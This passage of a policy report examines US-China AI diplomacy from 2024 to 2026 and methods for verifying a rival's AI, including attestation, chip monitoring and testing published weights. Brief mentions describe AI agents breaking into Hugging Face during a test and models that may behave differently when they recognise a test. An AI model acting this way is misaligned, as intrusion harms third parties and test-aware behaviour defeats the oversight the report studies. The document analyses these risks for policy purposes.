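CAC has the power, at least over public services. But its expertise is in online content, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. If Beijing had CAC certify weapons risks, American officials would receive safety certificates from an agency that also controls what Chinese people may read. They might believe its findings on pathogens anyway, but the arrangement would be hard to defend in Congress.

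The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Several members evaluate models, but the network itself does not. Its name is the one most likely to mislead a foreign negotiator, and people often present it as China's counterpart to CAISI or UK AISI. Chinese government testers also seem to work less closely with the country's developers than CAISI does with American ones.

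Each candidate has a drawback. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a detailed framework and testing experience but no legal authority. CAICT is close to the industry ministry, but that ministry shares responsibility for AI with at least half a dozen other agencies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a respected director, Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, but it was founded only in 2025. The police and intelligence ministries have skilled hackers, but American officials would be least willing to work with those ministries.

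The gap may not last. Asia Society expects that talks with the United States could push Beijing to concentrate testing in fewer, more powerful institutes, though it thinks the wider process will take at least one to two years. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China could therefore start holding models back before it has decided who should test them. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August and presented the decision as its own.

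The United States has gone a little further than China in linking tests to government decisions, although not by design. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, lifted its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after CAISI tested their safeguards. But the export law behind that order would not help Commerce certify a Chinese model, and no official in Beijing has an equivalent role.

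## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to people. The US Treasury secretary says their leaders have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has publicly promised the other to limit a model, open a laboratory or accept a test result.

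### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions such as controls on AI chips.

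The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say this mismatch let the discussion drift into politics and trade. The mismatch may not fully explain the drift, because China also sent agencies that knew about AI, although its diplomats were in charge. Geopolitechs lists the Cyberspace Administration of China and the science and industry ministries among the participants.

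That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let software launch nuclear weapons, so officials had to negotiate only when and where to say so. This is an example of parallel action, in which each side reduces a risk for its own reasons and shares information without exchanging binding commitments.

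### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped for about two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date their revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic refused.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit doesn't mention this discussion. Before the ministry's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from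 non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

Relations over AI worsened that summer. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's model, and suggested the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the accusation groundless. The same day, Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development because China would not.

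China's state broadcaster had meanwhile published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes two conditions: that the countries distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

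Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the notification system in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, prints the two official announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name they use for AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

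*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's English statement did not use it. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one government has described an agreement.

The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details" and reports no major breakthroughs. Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always remain under human control. Earlier that month, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

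### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, in prepared remarks before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This was the clearest official sign so far that the two countries might compare safety assessments, but it stated only what one side expected. When Bessent described the results of the summit on CNBC ten days later, the reported remarks covered military AI, chips and trade, but not testing.

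Bessent reported an agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A general who approved an air campaign and then let software choose the targets would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out at the end of November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

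Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and mentions no plans for a further AI agreement.

### What each side has to believe

None of these steps includes inspections or an agreed way to settle disputes. They differ in how much one government has to trust what the other says.

| Step | What one side has to believe | What it can check |
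|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The other's leaders keep the launch decision with people | Almost nothing |
| AI dialogue, agreed in 2026 | The other side is worth talking to | Who attends and how much they know |
| Exchange of testing practice, expected by Bessent | The other side uses the tests it describes | Whether a test works, but not whether anyone applies it |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A warning is honest, and silence means that nothing serious has happened | Whether a warning fits the damage on its own networks |
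| Military understanding, November 2026 | The other's armed forces keep people in the decisions | Almost nothing in peacetime |

The nuclear statement can survive without verification because a leader who let software make the launch decision would gain little and run a terrible risk. The same is probably true of letting software decide to start a war. Letting it make decisions during a war is more tempting, because waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing to an enemy that doesn't wait. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating is larger and the chance of detection is no better, so the broader version of the Shenzhen understanding is less likely than the narrower one to hold in a war.

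The exchange of testing practices requires less trust than any recognition agreement would. If Chinese experts describe a way to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, CAISI can try it on a model of its own and see whether it works. The Americans would learn something useful even if no Chinese developer ever ran the test.

### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Both governments have announced the channel in a single sentence. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for such a line just after the Geneva talks, so the idea is at least two years older than the agreement.

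The threshold for reporting may matter most. Suppose an AI-driven attack from American servers hits a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think it equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. They expect Washington to report 80 per cent of its accidents and to pass off 10 per cent of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning would then raise the chance that it was an accident from 50 to 89 per cent, and silence would lower it to 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that having a channel can make silence look more suspicious. If Washington said nothing only because it thought the incident too small to report, Chinese officials could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

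An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to draw the line. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack arose from one private company's test and hit another company, so neither government was directly involved. But these agents might as easily have attacked a Chinese site. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the attack.

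The September announcements did not say who would staff the channel either. A duty officer at a ministry can pass on a message but may not understand it, and the engineers who would understand it mostly work for companies. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that the existing lines, such as the leaders' hotline and the defence telephone link, fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Their record is also poor. Lim and Kok recall that after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

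The governments also have not said what should happen after a warning. The side receiving it would want to ask questions, see technical logs and eventually learn what caused the incident. Without follow-up, a government could use the channel to excuse a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, proposed that the United States open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. That would have been good practice, since the attack was already public and the Chinese side could have compared the briefing with outside investigations.

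### The case for talks without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest, with technical experts from government agencies meeting regularly to explain how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's cooperation. The dialogue would not cover chip controls, Chinese policy on open-weight models or Chinese access to American models, and any discussion of red lines would wait until the two sides had some confidence in each other.

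*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and binding agreements would be "a bonus". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. If a Chinese official says that China tests for a certain danger, the Americans should not simply believe it. A detailed conversation is good evidence of competence, because it often reveals whether the official has thought seriously about the problem, but it is only weak evidence of intentions.

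Sheehan also thinks that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none and race harder. That is plausible, though better information could also make them race harder if it showed that the other side was being careless.

The agreements of 2024 and 2026 fit this approach fairly well, because none makes one side's conduct depend on a concession by the other. Keeping AI separate from bargaining is harder in practice. An analysis from Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators are now the main coordinators of the AI talks, and predicts that the dialogue will therefore lean towards trade and export controls. In September the governments announced the incident channel alongside tariff cuts and purchases of coal.

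Parallel action also has a limit, as Bessent's remark about a pause illustrates. A government will adopt a precaution for its own reasons if it requires little sacrifice. But if a precaution means slowing down and perhaps losing the lead, each government may want to know that the other will slow down too. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

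### The case for limits and red lines

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants more than an exchange of methods. McGuire's goals include safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would keep those controls out of the safety talks.

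No agreement so far constrains China in this way. China's second condition, that American rules must first bind American companies, suggests that it would resist a deal that restricted Chinese developers more than American ones. McGuire's plan would also give up the use of chips as leverage, which the threat of delisting provided in the audit dispute. If chip controls will tighten whatever China does, China has little reason to accept limits in the hope of relief, though it might still accept them if it feared the technology enough.

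The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects something between a technical exchange and arms control. Under his proposal, which MacCarthy and Schonander also discuss, the two governments would manage crises together and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Four months later, the two governments had agreed in principle on an incident channel and, if Bessent's account is right, on a rough limit for military AI. They have moved closer to Triolo's proposal than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, but neither government has yet defined a red line precisely enough for the other to know when someone has crossed it.

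### Should loss of control come first?

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to focus on the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models, and on how both countries might slow development if necessary. It argues that mutual self-interest is enough for this. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a runaway American model that caused chaos in China could threaten its rule. The party therefore has a selfish reason to ask what the United States is doing to prevent that.

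Its report set out five results to aim for, which makes it unusually easy to compare with what happened.

| Proposal | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" | Agreed in principle, with no published details |
| A definition of "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on pacing AI development, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue, with a next round planned for November |
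| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None published |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate national statements on AI risks and benefits in general |

The two governments accepted the most practical proposal and largely passed over those about loss of control. One difficulty is that "loss of control" may mean different things in the two countries. Experts have been working on this unofficially. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a meeting at which American and Chinese participants used specific scenarios to compare what they meant by the term. This work is slow, but the term needs a shared meaning before anyone can test a model against a rule that uses it.

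The think tank also suggests that the United States might publish some research on keeping AI under control even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use that research to make their own models safer. This would be a form of parallel action that requires no agreement.

### Working with a rival you distrust

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues that safety work can go ahead while the two countries compete and distrust each other. Xiao proposes starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests are closest, and setting up a joint working group on how to test models before release and report failures. Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for substantive talks without publishing an agenda for them.

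The events of late 2026 support Xiao's main argument, since the New York talks went ahead twelve days after the American accusations about distillation. But those months also count against one of Xiao's recommendations, that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on the Monday of the Shenzhen summit, and by Bessent's account the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. They might have agreed on more without the new rules, but distrust did not prevent them from meeting or agreeing on something vague.

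Others suspect the talks mainly benefit the rival country. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further, which it did, though it might have done so without any talks.

Americans worry in turn that China could use the dialogue to obtain technology or easier access to chips. Sheehan takes this seriously and would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety promises for chips. Sheehan also concedes that explaining how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to explaining how to build it. Sheehan's example of something worth sharing even with an adversary is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can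 yet measure either figure reliably, so officials would have to judge each technique for themselves.

The talks have not loosened chip controls on China so far. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, as it had been before the Beijing summit. It is harder to judge whether either side has learned anything of military value, because neither government has published what its experts told the other side's.

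## What can be checked about a rival's AI without intrusive inspection?

American officials can probably find most large Chinese data centres from outside, and they can test any model whose weights a Chinese developer has published. They cannot tell from outside what the data centres are computing or what a developer's unreleased models can do. Chinese officials can check even less, because the weights of the leading American models are unpublished. To learn more, either government would need the other side to install monitoring equipment, give access to its sites or models, or let its staff answer questions.

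Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence for checking both declared and undeclared uses of large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips running for months. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify an agreement alone, so the system could still work if another layer failed.

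A paper published on 24 November 2026 by Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, these rely on people, cryptography and purpose-built equipment respectively. The paper treats the three as complementary and discusses how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. "This model is safe" is too vague to check and would have to become something more specific, such as "this model scored below 20 per cent on this test".

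The table orders the main methods by how much access they need.

| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support | What else it reveals | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power and chip records | None for satellites; utilities' or suppliers' records for the rest | A data centre of roughly this size exists | Pace of construction, power supply, who buys chips | In use |
| Tests of open-weight models | None | These published weights can do this task | Weaknesses that attackers could also use | In use |
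| Attestations and cryptographic proofs | Hardware that both sides trust | An agreed test ran on an agreed model, with this result | When and how often the developer runs tests | Some parts exist, but not a system ready for rival states |
| Devices attached to chips | Installation in data centres | The declared work accounts for what the chips did | Capacity, bottlenecks, possibly the work itself | Mostly research and design |
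| Interviews and site visits | Staff and sites | Almost any claim, with varying reliability | Whatever staff know or visitors notice | Long used in other fields |

### What shows from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that observers can usually detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

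The estimate depends on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building covers only about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

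The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin because it comes from a single public project, a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. It is also unclear how many factories and warehouses the classifier would wrongly flag across a country as large as China. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis can show detection is possible at this size but can't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

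A site at this limit is small for frontier training. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule treated models as sensitive. A developer in a hurry would want a bigger site, which would be easier to find. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of any verification system to fail. Even now, they cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that a government is actively hiding, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

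Electricity records could narrow the search for large data centres, since a data centre's demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though it probably misses some Chinese ones. That is few enough to examine one by one, even after adding the factories and cryptocurrency mines with similar demand. But the records belong to utilities, and a Chinese utility would need Beijing's permission to share them.

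Researchers know more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The large sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

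New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. These would cover where exported chips are, who uses them and whether that use is prohibited. The paper designs the checks for US export controls but notes that they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

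This supply chain gives Washington much more information than it gives Beijing. American law applies to many of the companies in it, and most of the others are in countries friendly to the United States. Chinese officials who wanted to count the chips in American data centres would have to rely on those companies' records or on their own spies. But American export checks would miss chips that Chinese companies design and make at home.

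One-sided methods such as satellite imagery do not show what anyone is computing. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore finds them useful for learning the broad shape of another state's investments, but of limited use for checking compliance with rules about computation. For example, satellite images can support a claim that a data centre exists, but not that its owner has tested a model for biological risks.

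### Testing the models a rival has published

Open weights make it easier to confirm that the tester has the right model, one of the main problems in evaluating a foreign system. Everyone downloads the same file, and two governments can check that their copies match by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. They can then run whatever tests they like without asking the developer, who doesn't learn which tests they chose.

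CAISI has already used this approach on models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Such tests can support the fairly precise claim that a given set of weights, run in a given way, can complete a given task. They also let the developer's country check the tester's work. If CAISI publishes its questions and settings, a laboratory in Shanghai can repeat the test on the same weights and compare scores. However, CAISI keeps some of its questions private, so nobody else can repeat that part of the test.

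The approach favours the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. American evaluators can run China's best published models on their own servers. Chinese evaluators can do this only with less capable American models, because the strongest are available only through their developers, who don't offer them in China.

Chinese experts have noticed the imbalance. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong adds that when a model is certified as safe, it is seldom clear whether the developer alone assessed it, and that access to models follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5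 only partly fits the complaint about access, because it shut out British evaluators as well as Chinese ones.

Testing published weights gives the United States no information about models that a Chinese company or ministry keeps to itself, and those could be the more dangerous ones. This American advantage also depends on business decisions in China that could change, as Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 showed. If Chinese developers stop publishing weights, Washington will lose its easiest check without anyone having broken an agreement. Washington might hasten that change by using test results mainly to discredit Chinese products, because developers would then have less reason to make testing easy.

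### Proving that a test was run

For closed models, one government needs evidence about a computation run on the other's hardware, preferably without seeing the model. A signed, tamper-evident statement about what was run, called an attestation, could provide that evidence.

Suppose the two governments have agreed on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The developer commits to a model by handing over its fingerprint but not its weights. A chip with built-in security features then loads the model and the test program, runs the test, and signs a record of the score and the fingerprints of both. The other government checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected. Ben Harack, who led the Oxford report, explains in Lawfare (2026) that such techniques can make one side certain that the right code ran on the right data, while seeing only the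 result. They would especially suit tests for weapons risks, because the model's answers in those tests are themselves dangerous.

Both sides would need to be able to read the test program, since the developer would want to be sure it reported only the score. That would be a problem for a secret test such as the classified American benchmark for hacking.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common, and think that chips with the right features could eventually give the most detailed evidence of any layer. But China would have to trust chips designed by American companies, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Researchers still need a good way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Attestation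 could therefore spare the two countries repeated visits, but only after experts from both had examined the hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps and other equipment to control the movement of information, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

The Oxford report is fairly optimistic about how long this will take. In July 2025 it judged that nobody could yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. This estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. For AI in weapons, the report expected only limited verification even after those five years. Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They found a plausible solution to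 every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based layers until researchers have built working versions and tried to break them.

Dong makes the political case for such tools. Dong rejects the common view that the two countries should rebuild trust before they cooperate, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. Dong wants rigorous tests before release for abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and the developer would not be the only one to hold them. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require.

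This argument's origin in Beijing matters because Dong concedes that Washington has reason to doubt an unverified Chinese pledge. But Dong is an academic and was not stating Chinese policy. The proposal also goes beyond what Chinese law requires of developers, since the filing system sends their test reports to officials and publishes no scores.

### Why a proven result is not proof of safety

Even a perfect attestation establishes only that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, which doesn't settle whether the model is safe. Baker and colleagues make this point about technical rules in general. A government that can confirm a model scored below some limit still needs a separate analysis to show that staying below the limit deals with the danger.

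Even if a flawless cryptographic proof shows that a model gave no dangerous answers to 300 questions about pathogens, its true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 1 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). This assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what a malicious user might ask. At that rate, someone who kept asking would eventually get a dangerous answer. The proof doesn't establish whether that risk is acceptable.

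The test questions may not be a fair sample either. An attestation that GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious questions about hacking would have been accurate but seriously misleading, since the model refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and a proof that the test ran correctly would not reveal this. Dong concludes from such problems that verification has to continue after release and cannot be "a one-off certificate".

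So cryptography can do more to address doubts about intentions than doubts about competence. It can make it very hard for a rival to lie about a test score, but it can't improve a poor test. If two governments don't know how to measure a danger, cryptography would only make them more certain of a score that might not mean much.

Proof of a test score is still useful. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, a problem both within each country and between them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the EU, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but these reports do not replace outside checks. An attested score would at least settle whether the developer had run the test, so the two sides could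 focus on whether the test was a good one.

### Devices, interviews and visits

The remaining methods are intrusive by any normal definition, though some are much more so than others.

Two of the six layers use separate devices in data centres. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange so that a computer can check it against what the owner declared. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Both can often work with existing chips, which is their main advantage over built-in security features. However, the strongest kind of tap would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

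Sensors can help check whether a data centre's declared work matches its actual computing use. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips declares work that should take 200,000 of the 240,000 chip-hours available in a day. If the power readings are typical of about 200,000 chip-hours, the declaration is plausible. If they suggest 235,000, the owner would need to explain the difference. The checkers could also rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides had secured, and compare the results. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to predict the power a given job should use and how to deal with the small random differences that can appear when the same model runs twice.

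Developers have shown some interest in these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies and government institutes voluntarily try out such devices. A pilot inside one country would show whether they work and what they reveal before either government had to let in the other's devices.

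Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could start sooner than methods that do. An engineer may know about a hidden project, a failed test or an altered record that no sensor would pick up. But nobody knows how often engineers would come forward, or how well interviewers would recognise a lie. Someone who reports a secret state programme to a foreign government risks prosecution in either country. Interviews are also hard to keep narrow, because an engineer who knows about the safety tests will often know how the developer trained the model.

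National intelligence requires no permission, and both countries already gather it. But a government often can't share its evidence without exposing the source.

Most designs for an international AI agreement still involve on-site inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included inspectors and only four included verification by the chips themselves. Their fallback for chips that nobody can monitor reliably is to switch them off and keep confirming that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing, but the owner loses the use of it.

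Baker and colleagues warn that verification equipment could leak sensitive information, slow innovation or concentrate power in whoever controls it. They are particularly cautious about devices that could also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a device for enforcement.

### Daley's feedback argument

Daley argues that better verification technology can make agreement harder, even though it would seem to reduce intrusion by letting each side check more while seeing less. The argument concerns an imagined treaty requiring the United States and China to declare any very large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither country would have to limit its AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing.

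Even narrow records could reveal a lot under such a treaty. A series of attestations might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing is. The other side could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out a model's development schedule. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

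Daley describes the result as a loop. A country that fears what a rival might infer from its data hands over less, which leaves the rival less sure that the country is complying. Better analysis restores some of the rival's certainty but makes it harder for the monitored country to know what else the rival can learn, so the country assumes the worst and restricts access again. Meanwhile, opponents of the treaty in the rival's capital point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the loop raises the minimum monitoring that the rival will accept and lowers the maximum that the monitored country will allow.

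Daley proposes a requirement called "filterability". The monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore anything else they see is not enough. In practice, the two sides would agree on what an attacker might try to learn, measure how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines several sources, and limit how long anyone keeps the data.

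Nobody has shown that a rival's AI can be checked on the scale of a treaty without leaking sensitive information. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but accepts that it doesn't establish the same for a whole system facing a hostile state. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, can limit what is in its own record, but an intelligence agency can still draw inferences from the proof's timing or from sources that the treaty doesn't cover. So even if Dong is right that cryptography can prove an event while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data, a rival might still learn something useful.

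Daley warns of the loop but doesn't measure how strong it is. The X-ray scanner for Soviet missile canisters shows that a well-designed instrument can sometimes increase certainty without exposing much else. The loop would also be weaker for a single safety test before a model's release than for constant monitoring of training, because one test produces far fewer records to analyse.

Daley proposes that engineers from both countries test candidate systems before either government takes a firm position. An international group of seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that research on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides keep the most sensitive methods secret and publish only its conclusions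 and how uncertain they are. Both sides would still face the problem of whom to trust, but only for a small group of experts.

### How computing growth shortens the time to respond

Even a reliable check is of little use if the result comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models mathematically how long one rival would have to react if the other secretly broke an agreement to pause frontier AI. No such pause is expected between the United States and China, but the model shows why a level of monitoring that is adequate at first may later fall short.

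In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both pause. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress had come from learning what the leader had already done, and there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster, even though the capability gap has not changed.

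Let *C* be the value to a country of a pause that both sides keep, *T* the value of breaking it without being caught in time, and *R* the value of an open race. Monitoring produces a discovery at an average rate of *m* per month, and the other side has *w* months in which a discovery is still useful. The chance of escaping discovery for that long is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so a country keeps the pause if

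$$C \;\ge\; (1-e^{-mw})\,R + e^{-mw}\,T, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{w}\,\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}$$

With Gan's illustrative values (*C* = 2.5, *T* = 3.2 and *R* = 1), the logarithm is 0.383. Monitoring then needs only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a violation in time, but the time available keeps shrinking.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) |
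|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
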